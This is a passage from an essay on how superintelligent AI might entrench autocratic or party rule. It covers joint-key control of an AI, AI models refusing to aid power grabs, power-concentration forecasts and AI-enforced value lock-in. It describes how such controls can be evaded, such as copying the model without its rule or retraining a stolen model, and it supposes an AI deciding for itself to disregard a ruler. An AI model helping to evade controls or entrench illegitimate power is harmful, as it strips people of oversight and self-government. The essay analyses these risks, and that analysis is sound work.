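But the scheme counts keys, and one leader may control several of the people who hold them. Suppose a general secretary wants to get sole command and needs enough of his six colleagues to sign. If they are independent, each might have a 30% chance of agreeing. If they owe him their careers, it might be 70%. The chance that he gets the signatures is:

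| | Four of seven must sign | Six of seven must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent colleagues | 26% | 1% |
| Colleagues who owe him their careers | 93% | 42% |

The higher threshold helps, but who the colleagues are matters more in this example. If the general secretary can also dismiss members and give their keys to new people, he can keep replacing members until enough of them support him. The rule would have to cover appointments as well as orders, so that no one person could replace a key-holder.

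Delegation is another weakness. Seven people can vote on whether to start a war, but not on the millions of instructions that a government gives its staff every day. They would have to let someone manage the AI between meetings. In 1979, three Soviet ministers with similar delegated power took the country into Afghanistan, and the rest of the Politburo signed the decision. In the United States, two officers have to act together to launch a nuclear missile from its silo, but the president alone can order the launch. A party could easily end up with the same arrangement, with elaborate checks on its technicians but none on its leader.

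Someone could also evade the rule by copying the AI and running the copy without the rule. To prevent this, the members would need to rely on the guards at the data centres, or have the superintelligence monitor its own hardware and report any attempt to all seven of them.

Joint control is therefore most practical for a party that already rules collectively. Its members could insist on joint control, and the AI would make their bargain much more secure than any party statute could. A dominant general secretary would have no reason to agree. The same technology could thus strengthen either collective or personal rule, depending on who held more power when the party installed it.

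### AI that refuses to help

A ruler's AI might be able to refuse orders, as his soldiers can. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, describing how the company wants Claude to think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those others unnecessary, so Claude should refuse as a conscientious soldier or official might.

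The constitution tells Claude to judge the legitimacy of a bid for power by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are open about what they are doing. It lists helping with the most extreme and illegitimate seizures of power among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

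This could make a difference in a country whose developers want it and whose government lets them keep it. It would also hinder an autocrat who rents his AI from such a developer. But an authoritarian state that trained its own superintelligence would choose its own rules, and if it stole a model that refused to cooperate, it could try to retrain the model. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to stop helping if someone steals it, but the constitution can't bind a model that the thieves train from it.

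A ruling party might still want an AI with a narrower rule against helping any leader break the party's own procedures. Such an AI would have protected Beria's colleagues by refusing to help him seize power unlawfully. However, a strong leader can often get what he wants by following the procedures. China abolished its presidential term limit through a legal vote, so an AI that objected only to unlawful seizures of power would have allowed it.

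Anthropic's broader test would catch that case, since few checks on Xi remained. But it would probably also count against the whole party, which nobody elected either. A politburo that wants protection from its general secretary needs an AI that can tell a legitimate party leader from an illegitimate one but still accepts that the party may rule without elections. Its members might struggle to write this distinction down, and any vagueness would favour whoever interprets it.

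### Whether AI makes autocrats less secure

Some researchers think AI could weaken dictators. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) accepts that AI gives them scale, speed and efficiency, but points out that activists also use it to organise and hold governments to account. It also says corruption has become much harder to hide.

Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest a different weakness. People often obey because they believe the state sees everything. This belief lets a regime control far more people than it can watch, but it is fragile. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly changed the COVID health codes of people who had lost access to their savings, to stop them from traveling to protest at their banks. Anyone who heard about this learned that local officials could manipulate the system for their own purposes. People who pretend to be loyal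 also mislead the ruler about how popular he is.

AI could also help plotters by reducing the number of people they need. If each conspirator has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with twenty people has a 36% chance of staying secret, and one with three people has an 86% chance. An officer who could take over a fleet of drones with two friends would therefore be more dangerous than a general who had to approach twenty colonels.

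These points are fairly convincing for the next few years, when opponents may have AI about as good as the government's. They are less convincing if a ruler has the only superintelligence. Activists with an ordinary chatbot would be trying to outwit a system far more capable than they are, and that system could truthfully warn the ruler that he was unpopular.

The point about plots holds up better, since the plotters could have access to the same superintelligence. But a successful plot would give three people, and perhaps soon one, the power that the ruler had. An autocrat can be insecure without his colleagues gaining any collective control over him. Roman emperors lived in danger from their guards, but guards who overthrew an emperor generally replaced him with another.

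### A forecast

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If the chance of both were 50%, and we ignored every other route to such an outcome, the overall probability would be about 12%. The estimate comes partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses, and nonplus gives wide ranges around it. It is a careful person's opinion about something that has never happened, so it would be a mistake to rely on the difference between 23% and, say, 15% or 35%.

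Nonplus's breakdown of the risk is more informative. Scenarios in which a head of government takes part account for over half of it. Two of them contribute most: in one, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total, because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

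The same reasoning could apply inside a party. A general secretary already heads the government, so no higher authority would stop him. A security chief or the head of a state laboratory would first have to overcome him, much as a company would have to overcome its government.

The forecast doesn't distinguish one ruler from a small group. "Fewer than 25 people" could mean Xi Jinping alone or the entire 24-member Politburo elected in 2022.

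## Rule that no longer ends with the ruler's death

An autocrat whose AI had replaced his soldiers and officials would still grow old. Death has limited the harm even the most secure rulers could do. Nobody dared to remove Stalin, but his colleagues began emptying the camps within a month of his death.

### Why successors often relax a regime

Caplan bases his argument about totalitarianism on cases like this. In his extracts on Econlib, he points out that repression eased after Stalin and Mao died, and that Hitler's Reich lost a war within thirteen years. He asks whether totalitarian regimes have to be short-lived or whether the world has been lucky. Abandoned Footnotes, a political theory blog, describes the same softening in East Germany when Erich Honecker succeeded Walter Ulbricht, and calls the pattern common but not universal.

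In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan discusses a reader's summary of his view, which is that totalitarian regimes could last indefinitely if successors were as ruthless as founders. Soviet leaders after Stalin lost their nerve, and the process ended with Gorbachev. Caplan thinks contact with freer countries helps cause this loss of nerve. A totalitarian state that hides the outside world from its future leaders falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them see it, some of them stop believing in the system. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

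Successors are not always milder. Stalin took power after Lenin died in 1924, and rule in North Korea has passed from father to son twice without becoming much less harsh. A succession is somewhat like picking a new ruler at random from the people near the top, so whoever follows a ruler as extreme as Stalin will usually be an improvement.

### Ageing is only one way to lose power

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's guess that a Stalin who never aged would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Sandberg, who studied future technologies, disagreed. He fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders and estimated that authoritarian rulers who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer than the current average of about twelve. The increase is small because most dictators lose power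 to dangerous people around them before old age matters.

A simple calculation gives much the same answer. If a ruler has a 6% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2% chance of dying, he stays in power for 12.5 years on average (1/0.08). Without ageing or illness, he stays for 16.7 years (1/0.06). But if an AI already protects him from rivals, only death can end his rule, and a cure for ageing would remove that too. Sandberg's estimate is therefore reassuring about a longevity drug in today's dictatorships, but much less so if the dictator has an obedient superintelligence.

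A few rulers are also unusually secure, which an average doesn't show. If there were 100 ageless dictators, 98 with a 6% risk of losing power each year and two with a 0.1% risk, about two would still be in power after a century. Each survivor would have about a 90% chance of being one of the two secure rulers. Caplan's 80% implies that Stalin's yearly risk was only about 0.3%, so he and Sandberg may disagree mainly about how typical Stalin was.

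Rulers have taken an interest in living longer. Stalin had a life-extension programme, and in September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150. The subject is becoming more pressing for dictators, whose average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup. Democratic leaders still average about 55.

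### How AI could keep a regime's values fixed

A ruler doesn't have to live forever for his wishes to outlast him. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the main argument for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which William MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that wanted to preserve a set of rules would:

1. train an AI to understand the rules and to have enforcing them as its goal;
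2. put the police and military machines under that AI, and have them stop anyone from building disloyal ones;
3. store copies of the AI in several places, so that no fire or bomb could destroy them all;
4. reload an original copy from time to time to check whether the versions in use, which keep learning, still have the same goal.

The third step works because people can copy digital files exactly and compare them. As long as most copies are intact, engineers can repair the rest. If each of seven copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about one in three million, or about 0.3% over 10,000 years.

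The fourth step concerns how a regime's aims drift over time. Americans have preserved the text of their constitution since 1787, but judges still have to infer how its authors would have applied it to new questions such as wiretaps. A regime that kept its original AI could ask it how the founders' aims apply in such cases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could keep replacing its whole AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal version, so no new generation of officials would come to doubt the regime.

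People's preferences might change less too. MacAskill expects that a government able to choose the preferences of new digital minds, and perhaps of children, would create subjects who approved of it. It would then have little need for surveillance or secret police.

He also imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In the earlier calculations, this is a committee whose members' values have a correlation of 1. Stalin probably would not have agreed to it, since each copy would have his ambition, suspicions and talent for intrigue, and an AI with no ambitions of its own would suit him better.

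Early on, a regime needs only enough security to reach the next stage. MacAskill gives the example of leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, they have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. If they also halve the risk with each new stage, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. None of this technology exists yet. The leaders would also have to foresee every serious threat, but a superintelligence would help greatly with that.

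### Ten rulers in turn or one for good

Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of being cruel, whoever came before. We can compare ten rulers who govern for equal periods with one who governs for the whole time:

| | Ten rulers in turn | One permanent ruler |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cruel ruler | 65% | 10% |
| Expected share of the time under cruel rule | 10% | 10% |
| Cruel rule more than half the time | 1 in 7,000 | 10% |
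| Cruel rule the whole time | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If each ruler independently has a 10% chance of being cruel, ten successive rulers will probably include at least one cruel ruler (1 − 0.9¹⁰ is 65%), but that ruler's reign will end. A single permanent ruler will probably not be cruel, but if they are, people can't wait for the reign to end. The standard deviation of the share of time under cruel rule is about 9 percentage points with ten rulers and 30 with one. Whether the wider spread is worse depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, as it does when comparing one ruler with a committee.

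The ten rulers are much more dangerous if any of them can stop the succession. Suppose cruel rulers would make their rule permanent and decent ones would step aside. The chance of permanent cruel rule by the tenth reign would then be 65%, and the expected share of those ten reigns under cruel rule would rise from 10% to 41%. Over enough reigns, permanent cruel rule would become almost certain.

This gives even a decent ruler a reason to keep power. MacAskill observes that leaving the future open can seem morally reckless if fascists might take over later. But a ruler who reasons this way has to be right about his own decency, and few dictators have thought of themselves as cruel. It would be safer for him to use his power to prevent anyone, including himself, from ruling permanently.

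### A permanent person and a permanent party

If one person controls the AI, it does whatever that person wants. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values, but the dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him. A cruel dictator may also stay cruel for a long time. Althaus and Baumann cite research that found malevolent traits fairly stable over people's lives, but those were ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how three hundred years of absolute power would affect someone.

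A decent ruler could also become cruel. If the chance of this were 1% in each decade, the chance of it happening at least once in a thousand years would be 63%. He might become decent again later, unless he had used technology to fix his new beliefs in place. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own convictions that precisely.

Mental decline is a more familiar problem. When Brezhnev became ill, his colleagues could govern around him, with mixed results. A superintelligence that obeyed only Brezhnev would have had to act on whatever he said, or else decide for itself when he no longer meant it. A ruler could tell the AI in advance to ignore him if he became confused, but that would give it the power to depose him. The problem might never arise, since an AI that could stop ageing could probably also prevent dementia.

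A party can rule indefinitely without any of its members living forever. If a committee of seven replaces one member every two years, it is entirely new after fourteen years, and the newcomers can abandon their predecessors' mistakes. But leaders who don't age might never retire. Sandberg proposes term limits to stop people from holding jobs indefinitely, though a strong leader can abolish such limits, as Xi did.

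The party could instead write into the AI a doctrine that binds every leader. As with joint authorisation, leaders who fear one another have more reason to accept this than a sole ruler does. But it would also make any mistakes in the doctrine harder for later leaders to correct.

China came close to trying this without AI. In February 1977 the party's main newspapers published a promise to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided on and follow whatever instructions he had given. By the end of 1978, Deng and his allies had discredited this promise, and the market reforms followed. An AI enforcing the promise would have stopped those reforms. An AI enforcing the party's 1969 constitution would have tried to install Lin Biao, whom the text named as Mao's successor, even though he had died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.

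The members could allow amendments, for example if six of seven agreed. Without such a clause, they could all come to regret the doctrine and still be unable to change it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI-enforced treaties that bind their parties in this way. A sole ruler who can still give new orders can at least cancel the old ones.

Even an amendment clause is useless if nobody wants to use it. MacAskill gives the example of a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making his preference for his party irrevocable. In a party whose members compete to look loyal, anyone who declined to do the same would attract suspicion. Such a party could keep electing new leaders and holding votes for centuries with the same result every time.

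### What could still bring it to an end

The economist Robin Hanson, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last for centuries while their values change a great deal, and software never dies but often stops working properly. He is right that survival alone isn't enough, but *AGI and Lock-in* adds a step that no city has had, which is to reload the founders and have them inspect the current government. Software usually fails because its surroundings have changed, and a stored doctrine could fail the same way. An AI trained on Mao's writings would have to guess what he would have wanted for digital minds, and a small difference in the guess might matter enormously.

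The ruler might also refuse to set the system up. An AI that will govern after his death needs the authority to act without him and some way of telling that he is dead. Someone could fake evidence of his death, or persuade the system that he was no longer mentally fit to rule. This resembles the crown-prince problem, in which a named heir has a motive to remove the ruler early, except that an aligned AI would not try to do so. A suspicious old ruler may still fear that it would. A party leadership might find the decision easier, because it has to plan for the deaths of its members anyway.

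Foreign rivals may be the most serious obstacle to lasting rule. Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, and Caplan argues that foreign prosperity helped end the Soviet one. Foreign prosperity would put less pressure on a regime if AI did the country's research, because its future leaders would no longer have to study abroad to keep up. Invasion may also become harder. MacAskill considers a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that each power keeps what it has indefinitely. North Korea's much richer neighbours have already left the Kims in place for decades.

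Foreign competition could still hurt a regime that had fixed a bad economic doctrine in its AI. The regime would fall further behind every year and might have to change the doctrine or lose its independence. Caplan's main political fear was therefore a world government, which would have no foreign competitors and whose subjects would have no other country to compare it with.
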